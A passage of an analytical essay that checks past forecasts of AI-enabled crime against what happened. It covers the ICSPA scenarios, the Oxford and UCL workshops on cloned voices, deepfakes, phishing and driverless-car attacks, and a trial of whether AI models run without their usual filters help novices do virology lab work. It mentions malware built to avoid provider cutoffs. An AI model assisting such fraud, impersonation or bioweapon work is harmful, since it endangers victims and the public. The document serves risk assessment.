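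In a 2024 lecture for Gresham College, Baines used the term "Delphi technique" for asking industry experts and following their consensus. But the survey had only one round, so respondents couldn't revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. As in the Pew poll on cyberattacks, they said whether they agreed with predictions instead of giving probabilities. For example, 63% agreed that by 2030 cybersecurity would consist largely of AI attacking and AI defending.

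Most of the statements concerned technology, so the survey could correct mistakes like Kinuko's contact lenses but was unlikely to reveal a crime that had been left out. Money is more prominent in the stories, however. Extortion is now one of eight categories of threat. In one episode, criminals hijack a city's street lights and make them call premium-rate phone numbers, whose owners collect the charges. Baines and Ferguson took the idea from an established telephone fraud and asked which new devices could be used in the same way.

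They also wrote that a live call from a faked relative asking for money "cannot be ruled out". Fraudsters were using cloned voices this way by 2023, seven years before the deadline. In another episode, hackers poison users by altering the recipes for their home food printers, which has not happened so far.

### Whether a scenario can be wrong

ICSPA described its stories as "not predictions of a single future" and said the events in them were plausible in some places but not inevitable everywhere. This reasonably answers the complaint that Kinuko's lenses never arrived. It is less convincing when the same team reports that 84% of its anticipated crimes came true, because a team that takes credit for correct forecasts should also be held to the wrong ones.

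Many readers took the stories as forecasts anyway. *Project 2020*, from the security industry event RSA Conference, says that the project "tries to predict" criminal opportunities, and Trend Micro referred to the white paper's "predictions". The US Justice Department library's abstract of ICSPA's *Project 2020 Scenarios for the Future of Cybercrime* (2013) says that attackers' use of the cloud and a more mature black market for virtual goods "will" come about. Vivid stories may encourage this reading, since Tetlock found that people assign higher probabilities to scenarios when they imagine them in detail.

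Baines made a better argument in her Gresham lecture. She said that a prediction doesn't have to be completely accurate to be useful, and that scenarios can reveal problems people miss when they study each technology alone. The Xinesys story supports her. The company's cloud contract includes backups in several locations to protect it from breakdowns and attacks. Nobody in the story demands a ransom, but a real company that had copied this precaution would have been better prepared for ransomware, provided that the attackers couldn't reach the backups.

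But a claim of usefulness needs evidence too. Trend Micro judged the project a success by its press coverage and the web series' awards, which show only that the stories reached an audience. Better evidence would be a dated record showing, for example, that a hospital separated its medical devices from its office network after its managers read the white paper, and that the devices kept working during a later attack. Even then, the managers might have made the change without the stories.

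To address that doubt, researchers could give 50 companies the scenarios and another 50 a plain list of current threats, then ask each company to choose ten protective measures within the same budget. Five years later, independent judges could compare how many of each group's measures would have limited the attacks that companies had suffered. If the two groups did equally well, the plain list would be the better choice because it is much cheaper to produce.

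## Two workshops on AI and crime, 2017 and 2019

In February 2017, 36 people met in Oxford for two days to discuss how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse artificial intelligence. Brundage, Avin and colleagues combined notes from the meeting with their own research in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In 2019, University College London (UCL) held a similar workshop, where 31 people rated each crime they considered. These ratings make the UCL ranking easier to check, although it covers up to 15 years, to about 2034.

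### The Oxford forecasts

Most of the Oxford participants were AI researchers, security scholars or people who studied the long-term risks of technology. They included Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, and Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. Eleven of the 36 belonged to two of the research centres that organised the event. The list of affiliations includes no police force, bank or victims' group.

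The first day began with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics. Small groups then discussed threats and, later, defences. On the second day, some participants voted on which defences seemed useful and practical. They did not vote on the threats, and the published account contains no ranking or probabilities.

Much of the argument was about how much work an attack takes. A fraudster can send the same crude email to thousands of people or spend time tailoring a message to one person, which is called spear phishing. If a tailored email takes half an hour to write and deceives one recipient in ten, ten hours of work produces 20 emails and two victims. If an AI system writes one every ten seconds, and the emails deceive only one recipient in twenty, the same ten hours produces 3,600 emails and 180 victims. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to weaken this trade-off between scale and quality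 in many kinds of attack. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had already demonstrated a system that wrote tweets to match each target's interests and got many people to click on a link.

They divided their forecasts into digital, physical and political threats. The digital threats included cloned voices, automated spear phishing and "WannaLaugh", an imaginary ransomware outbreak that spreads through software flaws found with AI. In the main physical scenario, a cleaning robot carrying a bomb enters a German ministry, recognises the finance minister and detonates it. The political threats included fake videos of leaders and software that identifies potential protesters for the police.

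The deadline for the scenarios is slightly unclear. Brundage and colleagues considered only AI that existed or was plausible within five years, which suggests February 2023. But that limit applied to the technology rather than the crimes, and they wrote that the scenarios were not "definitive forecasts". Co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke of the next five to ten years in SecurityWeek's *Top Experts Warn Against ‘Malicious Use’ of AI*, a news agency report from the time of publication.

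| Forecast | By February 2023 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals impersonate people with cloned voices | Hit | Common |
| Fake videos show political leaders saying things they never said | Hit, but often unconvincing | Common |
| Governments use AI to pick out potential dissidents | Already happening in China | Continued |
| AI writes tailored phishing messages | Mostly demonstrations | Common, but hard to count |
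| AI negotiates with ransomware victims | No known case | A ransomware group advertised it in 2025 |
| Flaws found with AI lead to a worldwide ransomware outbreak | No known case | No known case |
| Terrorists use drones that choose their own targets | No clear case | No clear case |
| A robot carries a bomb to a chosen victim | No known case | No known case |

The first cloned-voice fraud to attract wide attention came in 2019, when a British energy company sent €220,000 to a caller who sounded like the head of its German parent company. In 2022, a video appeared to show Ukraine's president telling his troops to surrender, but viewers quickly recognised it as fake.

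The forecasts about faking and analysing information were more accurate than those about robots. Brundage and colleagues had noted that much of robotics was advancing more slowly than the rest of AI. In the news agency report that SecurityWeek carried, Miles Brundage said he was particularly worried about terrorist drones and automated cyberattacks. Neither was a major problem by 2023, though criminals and state hackers have since begun to use AI agents in cyberattacks.

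### How the UCL workshop rated crimes

The UCL workshop had better access to people who deal with crime. Of its 31 delegates, 14 came from universities, ten from public bodies such as the National Crime Agency and the Home Office, and seven from the private sector. Most delegates were based in Britain.

Before the event, the organisers collected examples of AI and crime from research, news and fiction. Each of the four main sessions began with a briefing on one theme, such as fake content or autonomous vehicles, that described crimes the organisers had thought of. The delegates then worked in mixed groups of four to six academics, officials and business people. They rated the organisers' examples and any crimes they added themselves, including things that were not yet illegal.

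Each group rated every crime separately on four scales:

- **Harm** to victims or society.
- **Profit**, meaning how far the offender would achieve the aim of the crime, whether money, terror or something else.
- **Achievability**, meaning how feasible the crime was, given the technology, data and skill it required.
- **Difficulty of defeat**, meaning how hard it would be to prevent or detect the crime or make it unprofitable.

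Groups had to judge harm as if the crime had succeeded, so that doubts about its feasibility would not lower the harm rating too.

The groups rated the crimes by a method called Q-sorting. For each scale, a group had a grid of 16 squares, arranged in seven columns of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The delegates wrote each crime on a sticky note and moved the notes until the lowest-rated crime was on the far left and the highest-rated one on the far right. Only one crime could occupy each extreme, which prevented the bunching that made the Home Office panel's ratings hard to use. But the grid shows only how the crimes compare with each other, because one of them must take the top square even if all 16 are harmless.

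The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, merged crimes that were nearly the same and averaged the six groups' scores. They then rescaled the scores on each of the four scales to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They give a final count of 18 crimes but describe 20. Greatrix also gives 20 in *AI enabled future crime*, a summary that UCL's policy unit wrote for the Police Foundation.

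### How one low rating sinks a harmful crime

To rank the crimes, the organisers combined the four ratings into a severity score:

severity = min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit)

The first sum stands for how likely the crime is to succeed and the second for how much it matters if it does. The score is whichever sum is smaller, so a crime needs both to be high. Two crimes with invented ratings show the effect:

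| Rating | Attack on hospital networks | Fake restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Achievability | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| Difficulty of defeat | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Harm | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Profit | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Achievability + difficulty of defeat | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| Harm + profit | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| **Severity** | **−1.0** | **0.4** |

The fake reviews rank higher, although the hospital attack is far more harmful and profitable. Raising the hospital attack's harm to 3 would not change its severity score, because the score does not depend on the larger sum. But if better technology raised its achievability from −1.6 to 0.9, its severity would rise from −1.0 to 1.5.

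The formula is reasonable for a police force deciding what to prepare for this year, since it filters out far-fetched and trivial crimes. It is less suited to forecasting up to 15 years ahead for a fast-moving technology, because achievability is the rating most likely to change. A crime that is impossible today can rank near the bottom of the list even if everyone expects it to be easy in five years.

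It also does not account for a small chance of a very large loss. A 5% chance of losing £100 million has an expected cost of £5 million, while a 90% chance of losing £1 million has an expected cost of £900,000. A planner who wanted to limit losses would worry more about the first, but a low achievability rating could rank it below the second.

The profit scale raised terrorism's ratings, because a deadly attack could score for harm and then again for profit, since the attacker wanted that harm. The organisers acknowledged that harm and profit meant different things for terrorism and for a crime like embezzlement. They weren't sure how to weight the four ratings and called their approach "only broadly indicative".

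### The ranking and the record

The organisers sorted the crimes into high, medium and low concern. The table compares ten of them with what had happened by late 2026.

| Crime | UCL rating | Record to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation | High (ranked first) | Common, with some very large losses |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | No known attack |
| Tailored phishing | High | Common, but hard to count |
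| Large-scale blackmail | High | Occurs, often with faked sexual images |
| AI-written fake news | High | Common, with unclear effects |
| Learning-based cyberattacks | Medium | Occur, now with AI agents |
| Fake reviews | Low | Common |
| Stalking with AI | Low | Occurs, number unknown |
| Burglar robots | Low | No known case |
| Forged art and music | Low (ranked last) | Small frauds |

The ranking did little to separate the crimes that have happened from those that have not. Four of the five high-rated crimes in the table have occurred, but so have three of the four low-rated ones. However, the delegates were rating severity, so a fair test would compare the damage. Nobody records losses by these categories, and the best available figures cover only some of the frauds.

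### Impersonation and phishing

Audio and video impersonation scored highly on all four scales. The delegates imagined fraudsters posing as someone's child on a video call to an elderly parent, callers talking their way into secure systems, and fake videos of public figures. All three have happened in some form, though fraudsters posing as relatives usually clone a voice rather than appear on video. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, the FBI recorded $893 million in AI-related losses for 2025, of which older adults lost $352 million. These losses came from several kinds of scam, including calls from a supposed relative in distress.

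The delegates were wrong about who would lose the most in a single fraud. They gave impersonation its lowest of four ratings on profit, because they expected individuals to be easier targets than institutions. But Lawal and Jones, in *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, describe a company employee in Hong Kong who transferred $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of senior executives.

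Impersonation was also easy to predict by the time of the workshop. The fraud against the British energy company happened in March 2019, only a month after the workshop and more than a year before the organisers published the ranking. Greatrix mentions an older version of the scam in Mexico, in which actors played the relatives. The workshop therefore deserves credit mainly for ranking impersonation first.

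The FBI's figures for 2025 are the first to show how much of reported internet crime involves AI. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints about AI-related fraud, with an average loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all internet crime. The next table combines loss totals from IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, with the AI-related amounts in iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026).

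| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | Linked to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email fraud | $3 billion | Over $30 million | About 1% |
| Romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |

Victims can rarely tell whether a person or an AI system wrote an email, so the low share for business email fraud is weak evidence that tailored phishing was overrated. Brundage and colleagues had warned in 2018 that investigators would also find it hard to tell. A cloned voice or a faked video is easier to recognise afterwards, because the real person can say they never made the call.

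Some of the figures could also be too high, since a complaint may mention AI only because the fraudster promised profits from a non-existent AI trading program. The UCL list had a separate category, "snake oil", for frauds that only exploit AI's reputation, and rated it medium.

Many victims never report scams. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates that about 15 million American adults fell victim to scams in 2025, but the FBI received just over a million complaints. If AI was involved in the same 2% of scams as of complaints, it would have affected more than 300,000 people. This estimate is rough because people who lose a lot of money are probably more likely to report it.

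Companies that sell fraud protection publish more dramatic numbers. Axios' *AI is reinventing crime and cops aren't ready* (2025) quotes one that counted a deepfake attack every five minutes in 2024, or about 105,000 that year. Another reported a 3,000% rise in attempted deepfake fraud in 2023, which could have started from a handful of cases. Axios also quotes a Deloitte projection that American losses from fraud using generative AI will reach $40 billion by 2027. That looks too high even if most cases go unreported, since it is about 45 times the AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025 and nearly twice the reported losses from all internet crime.

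Mai and colleagues cite a test in which phishing emails written by six language models deceived 11% of the older people who had volunteered. That success rate would be very profitable at scale, but measuring the uplift from AI would require a comparison with emails written by people.

### Driverless cars as weapons

Delegates at the UCL workshop rated attacks with driverless cars as highly achievable and harmful. A single terrorist might send several cars at once without recruiting drivers. The delegates expected barriers and traffic restrictions to stop these attacks, as they stop attacks with ordinary vehicles, so they rated the crime low on difficulty of defeat. It still ranked among the six crimes of greatest concern.

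No company ran a large driverless taxi service in 2019. By the end of 2025, Waymo alone had about 3,000 driverless cars in the United States. No one is publicly known to have used one as a weapon. In November 2025, Axios still described hacked cars that drive off by themselves as a future crime. People have attacked the cars, though, as when a crowd in Los Angeles burned several during protests in June 2025.

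It would be easy to count this as a false alarm, but 3,000 cars are too few to show much. Suppose terrorists use three of the roughly 280 million vehicles registered in the United States in attacks each year. If they were equally likely to use any vehicle, the expected number of attacks with Waymo's cars would be

3 × 3,000 / 280,000,000 ≈ 0.00003 a year

or about one every 31,000 years. The absence of attacks is what anyone should expect at this stage, whether or not driverless cars eventually prove attractive to terrorists.

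A better reason to doubt the forecast is that ordinary vehicles are so easy to use in attacks. In January 2025, a man killed 14 people in New Orleans by driving a rented pickup truck into a crowd, which required no technical skill. The UCL organisers noted that an attacker with a driverless car would have to override safety systems designed to avoid pedestrians. Not needing a driver matters most to a group that wants to carry out several attacks at once or whose members are unwilling to die.

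### Cyberattacks, fake news, stalking and forgery

The crime that the workshop most clearly rated too low is the learning-based cyberattack. The delegates imagined software that would probe many systems at once, learn their weaknesses and attack them individually. They considered such attacks harmful and profitable but were less sure that anyone could carry them out, so the crime ended up in the middle group. The severity formula lowers the rating of any crime whose technology isn't ready.

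The delegates were thinking of reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Language models later made the attacks practical, though few people in 2019 expected them to find software flaws. Some of the delegates' caution still holds for malware that gets new code from an AI model as it runs. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* finds that such malware is unpredictable and stops working if the model's provider cuts off access. Trend Micro doesn't expect it to become mainstream. Maras (2026), in *AI crime*, describes a possible way to avoid depending on a provider, a criminal tool called Xanthorox whose developer purportedly hosts the models on private servers.

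AI-written fake news is now common, as the workshop expected, but the workshop rated the profit from it below average because fake news seemed hard to turn into money. By 2025, the company NewsGuard had found more than 1,000 websites that published AI-written articles with little human oversight, and many such sites earn money from advertising. It is much harder to establish whether they have changed the result of any election. Most of the sites are also legal, so this category is difficult to compare with the others.

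The workshop gave AI-assisted stalking a low rating for harm. The organisers stressed that stalking can be extremely damaging, but said it focuses on one person and has "no meaningful scope" for operating at scale. In 2025, a man in Massachusetts admitted to a stalking campaign in which he set up chatbots to pose as his victim and give strangers her address. There was still only one main victim, but the chatbots helped him recruit many harassers. Maras lists fraud and technology-facilitated violence, a term that usually includes online stalking, among the crimes for which offenders have used AI.

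The delegates ranked forgery last, which seems right because the workshop defined it narrowly, as selling art or music under a false name. In 2023, someone sold AI-made songs to collectors as unreleased recordings by the singer Frank Ocean, but made only about 13,000 Canadian dollars. Forged identity documents are a bigger problem. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* lists them among scammers' tools, along with fake profiles and cloned voices. A reader who saw only the word "forgery" at the bottom of the ranking could have wrongly concluded that the delegates had dismissed forged documents.

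### The missing crime

Neither workshop treated synthetic sexual images (AI-generated images or videos that show real people, or children, in sexual situations) as a separate threat. The technology was in use by late 2017, when people began to post videos on Reddit that put other people's faces onto the bodies of performers in pornography. Brundage and colleagues mention these videos as an early sign that people would stop trusting video, not as a harm to the people shown in them. The UCL exercise mentions pornography only in a low-rated category about evading AI detection, as something that offenders might hide from automatic filters.

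In September 2019, seven months after the UCL workshop, the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornography made without consent. Nobody at the workshop had listed such pornography, although it was the most common form of the crime that the workshop ranked first.

The problem has since grown to include images of children. Lawal and Jones report on a March 2025 workshop where participants heard about a study that collected 3,512 AI-generated abuse images from a single dark-web forum. The researchers judged 90% of them realistic enough to fall under the same law as real abuse images. Data from one forum can't show how common the crime is, but offenders were clearly producing such material in quantity. Participants also discussed offenders who turn innocent photos of children into sexual images and use them for blackmail. The UCL workshop had partly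 anticipated this, since its category of large-scale blackmail included using AI to fabricate evidence.

Later lists treat the subject differently. *Weaponizing Artificial Intelligence*, from EL PACCTO 2.0, a European and Latin American programme against organised crime, has a separate heading for AI-generated images of minors, alongside those for fraud, deepfakes and drones.

### Why the workshop got some crimes wrong

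One explanation for these errors is that the delegates tended to rate crimes that severely harmed individuals below those that did lesser or vaguer harm to large groups. The organisers noted this tendency and used it to explain why the delegates rated the harm of large-scale blackmail as only average.

This reasoning confuses the number of victims per offender with the total number of victims. A fraudster who takes £50 from each of 100,000 people causes £5 million of damage. If 100,000 stalkers each terrorise one person, there are just as many victims, and each suffers far more. None of the stalkers operates at scale, but the crime is widespread because the tools are cheap and many people want to use them. The delegates could have avoided this by estimating the number of victims and the harm to each separately.

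The neglect of single victims explains the low rating for stalking, but not the absence of sexual images. A low rating would have left them at the bottom of the list with stalking. They must have been missing before the rating began, either because nobody proposed them or because the organisers merged them into a broader category such as impersonation.

The organisers acknowledged that recent news also shaped the ratings. In 2016 and 2017, terrorists had driven vehicles into crowds in Nice, Berlin, London, Barcelona and New York, which probably made a driverless attack easy to imagine. During the workshop, newspapers reported that OpenAI was withholding GPT-2, a text generator, because it might be too dangerous to release. The organisers cited that story to support the high achievability rating for fake news.

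But news coverage can't be the whole explanation. Drone sightings had closed Gatwick Airport two months before the workshop, yet autonomous attack drones received only a medium rating. The deepfake videos on Reddit had also been widely reported a year earlier, but the delegates didn't include sexual images among the crimes they listed.

The organisers' examples probably had more influence on what was missing. Delegates heard a briefing with sample crimes before they rated anything, and people who have just read a list tend to think of variations on it. Delegates could add crimes, so the organisers weren't solely responsible for the gaps, but the published results don't show which crimes the delegates added. In 2002 the Home Office had instead begun with open questions, and its panel, which included child protection specialists, gave most of its highest ratings to threats involving child abuse.

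The UCL centre behind the 2019 workshop used a similar format in December 2024 for an event on crimes involving social robots. According to the British trade association techUK, the organisers again planned to supply all the background information, but they also invited civil society groups. Such groups may know of victims whom police and companies overlook. The organisers could find out what these groups add by asking everyone to list the crimes that worry them before the first briefing, and keeping the lists.

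## Forecasts of how much AI would help novices in a laboratory trial

The UCL delegates' ratings are hard to check, partly because nobody has measured how much AI contributes to each crime they rated. In the summer of 2025, the American research nonprofit Active Site measured how much AI helps novices with one skill that worries governments, the laboratory work needed to build a virus. During the trial, Active Site contacted the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, and the institute asked three kinds of expert to forecast the outcome. This is a rare case in which experts' numerical forecasts of AI's effect can be compared with the result of a randomised experiment.

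### 153 novices in a laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

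All participants had four hours of training in using language models, followed by 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions for reaching them. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Three of the trial's five tasks were its core: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce on its own. Building a dangerous virus would take similar skills, but also obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which the trial did not cover. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the success rate for each task.

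| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping cells alive | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

On the main measure, the uplift was −1.4 percentage points. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, so this difference doesn't show that AI hindered novices. The AI group did better on both tasks outside the core. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

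The trial was too small to narrow that range. Because so few people finished, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. Its results are good evidence against a very large uplift in mid-2025, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

### Which group came closest

Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table shows the median forecasts and their errors in percentage points. The implied uplift is the forecast with AI minus the forecast without it.

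| | Without AI | Error | With AI | Error | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | +1.4 | 16% | +10.8 | +8 |
| Virologists | 30% | +23.4 | 40% | +34.8 | +10 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | +5.4 | 27% | +21.8 | +15 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | | 5.2% | | −1.4 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who knew the most about this kind of work, made the largest errors.

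Chance doesn't explain the errors in the forecasts for the group with AI. If the true success rate had been 16%, as the superforecasters expected, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than 1%. Chance more plausibly explains the error in the whole panel's forecast of 12% for the group without AI, since at that rate the probability of five or fewer successes among 76 people would have been about 9%.

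The virologists' forecasts look better when judged on how much AI helps. They expected AI to make success 1.3 times as likely, whereas the superforecasters expected it to double the rate. Hong and colleagues used a pooled model to estimate a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, though with a wide margin of error. Subtracting or dividing medians is a rough method, because the median forecasts for novices with and without AI may come from different forecasters. But it suggests that the virologists misjudged the novices' ability more than the effect of AI. They may have forgotten how difficult routine laboratory work is for a beginner.

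Hong and colleagues, who designed the trial, made much the same mistake. To decide how many participants they needed, they assumed that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. The second figure was 35 points too high, even though they had consulted experts and run pilot tests. They also expected the novices to struggle with keeping cells alive, which turned out to be the easiest of the core tasks.

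Part of the error came from the other two tasks, but anyone who forecast 27% or 40% for the whole sequence must also have been too optimistic about the hardest task, assembling the DNA. Finishing all three tasks requires finishing that one, and only 16% of the AI group did.

### How firm the ranking is

Parry and colleagues tested whether the groups' forecasts differed by more than chance would explain, and none of the differences reached the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The closest was between the virologists and everyone else on the success rate with AI (p = 0.065). Comparing the superforecasters with the other two groups combined gave p = 0.239 with AI and p = 0.727 without it. The test compares averages, which a few very high forecasts can raise without moving the median, so a p-value of 0.727 is possible even with medians of 8% and 20%.

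They also resampled the forecasters many times, drawing new groups at random from the original ones and recalculating the medians. In more than 75% of these resamples, the superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The ordering therefore more likely than not reflects a real difference, but other forecasters would probably produce a different order fairly often.

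Scores on questions with known answers also support the ordering. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 such questions and picked out the most accurate fifth, which consisted of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If accuracy did not depend on which group people belonged to, a top 15 without any of the 17 virologists would occur less than 2% of the time. Parry and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff of one fifth was arbitrary, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

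It is less clear why the superforecasters did better. Every group's forecasts were too high, so the group with the lowest forecasts was the most accurate. The superforecasters may have understood the trial better, or they may be less inclined to predict large effects in general, which makes forecasts more accurate when the effect is small, as it often is. *Forecasting Social Science*, an analysis of 66 research projects with known results, found that forecasters overestimate treatment effects on average.

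Superforecasters don't always beat specialists either. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 people from both groups. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 shorter-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), it is still an open question whether superforecasters can estimate how much an AI model's abilities would help with a particular step of a cyberattack.

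### A test result that came years early

Forecasters made the opposite mistake in a related study the institute had run shortly before. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters several questions, including when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a written test about solving problems in virology experiments.

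Most of them thought this would happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, only months after the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Despite their record of accurate forecasts, the generalists made a similar mistake, expecting such abilities to take until about 2030. If they were generally reluctant to predict large changes, that would have made their forecasts more accurate for the trial but less accurate here.

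The two studies asked for different kinds of forecast. A capability forecast predicts what an AI system can do, such as reach a certain score on a test. An uplift forecast predicts how much better people will do at a task because they have the system. Someone can be too low on the first and too high on the second if they underestimate how fast models improve and overestimate how much a given improvement helps a novice.

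Williams and colleagues' experts did expect the test result to matter. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. These two figures fit together only if the experts thought the test result was unlikely to come soon. If q is the chance they gave it and r is the risk without it, then

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

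Since r can't be negative, q is at most 20%. Medians from different questions may not fit together exactly, but this limit is consistent with the dates the experts gave.

Once o3 had matched the team, the formula implied a risk of about 1.5%, but the 77 people whom Parry and colleagues later surveyed gave a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028. The two panels were different, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind. The experts who imagined a model with that score seem to have pictured one that was more dangerous in other ways too. The later panel may also have expected safeguards to work. The first panel had thought that protections on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would remove most of the extra risk.

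The trial's result changed opinions only a little. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

### From a correct answer to a finished task

A high test score becomes uplift only if several other things go right. The novice has to ask a useful question, notice when the answer is wrong and then carry out the work by hand. Suppose a model can give the right advice 90% of the time, a novice asks for it properly 60% of the time, follows it correctly 70% of the time, and has a 40% chance of succeeding at the bench after that. The novice's overall chance is

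0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4 ≈ 15%

A perfect model would raise the share of novices who succeed only to about 17%. If 12% would have succeeded with the internet alone, the uplift is 3 points with the first model and 5 with the perfect one. A test score measures only the first of the four numbers and has no comparison group.

Hong and colleagues found evidence of problems at several of these steps. Experts write biology test questions in technical language that novices may not know how to use. In the AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at keeping cells alive, the only task with enough successes to check. A model also adds little when a free video already shows what to do, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

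Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The forecasters resembled the group without AI, since most of them had to imagine how useful a model would be to a struggling beginner.

AI seems to help novices more when the task is to write something. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with those who had only the internet. The news site Transformer's article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described this as "almost five times more likely", but odds are different from probabilities. If 20% of the internet group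 had succeeded (odds of 1 to 4), multiplying the odds by 4.7 would give a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times as high.

Transformer also reports that AISI's internal studies found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model. This shows that novices can do the work, but five people in Active Site's trial did it without AI, so success alone is not evidence that the model helped.

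### What newer models might change

The models in the trial are well over a year old. Four new models came out while it was running, as Luca Righetti noted in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. Righetti, a senior author of the trial and a co-author of the 2025 forecasting study, wants researchers to run such trials about every six months. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but testing an extra model in the same trial would add little to the cost. Active Site says it intends to repeat the experiment, but as of early December 2026 no one appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models.

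The best evidence on what a repeat might find is a reanalysis of the original trial. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at the research organisations SecureBio and RAND read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on assembling the DNA because participants could plan it on a computer before they touched any equipment.

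Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) finished the task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, so the same 12 successes gave a rate of 21%, which seemed to show that manual skill was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes.

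This weakens the argument that novices will always fail for lack of manual skill. If a better model had led all 60 people who ordered materials to choose the right approach, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have assembled the DNA, compared with 18% of the group without AI. The estimate is generous, since the people who chose correctly were probably more able than the rest. Even then, unless the better model had also helped them produce the virus, no more than 18% of the AI group could have completed all three core tasks, so the panel's original forecast of 27% would still have been too high.

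Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many biology tests no longer distinguish between models, while recent models have improved most on hard questions that may matter more for real risks. These results still measure what models can do, not how much they help people in a laboratory. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

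One uplift experiment used a 2026 model, but on a software task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people working with Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Replacing one model with a newer one can therefore change the uplift a lot. However, the pilot had no group without AI, and software involves no manual work, so the result doesn't show how much Fable 5 would help a novice in a laboratory.

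After learning the trial's result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted the results of a repeat. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Half of the forecasters gave a figure between 6% and 7.5% for 2026. In a group of 77 people, the only result in that range is five successes.

Such close agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because everyone had just seen the same number. The forecasters may also have corrected too far. They expected little improvement from a year of new models, although the 2025 study had shown that such expectations can be badly wrong for test scores. Rodriguez and colleagues have since found that newer models avoid some of the mistakes that held the novices back. Twelve successes among 77 people would be a rate of 16%, which is what the superforecasters had predicted for 2025.

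## Expert estimates of AI-enabled cybercrime since 2025

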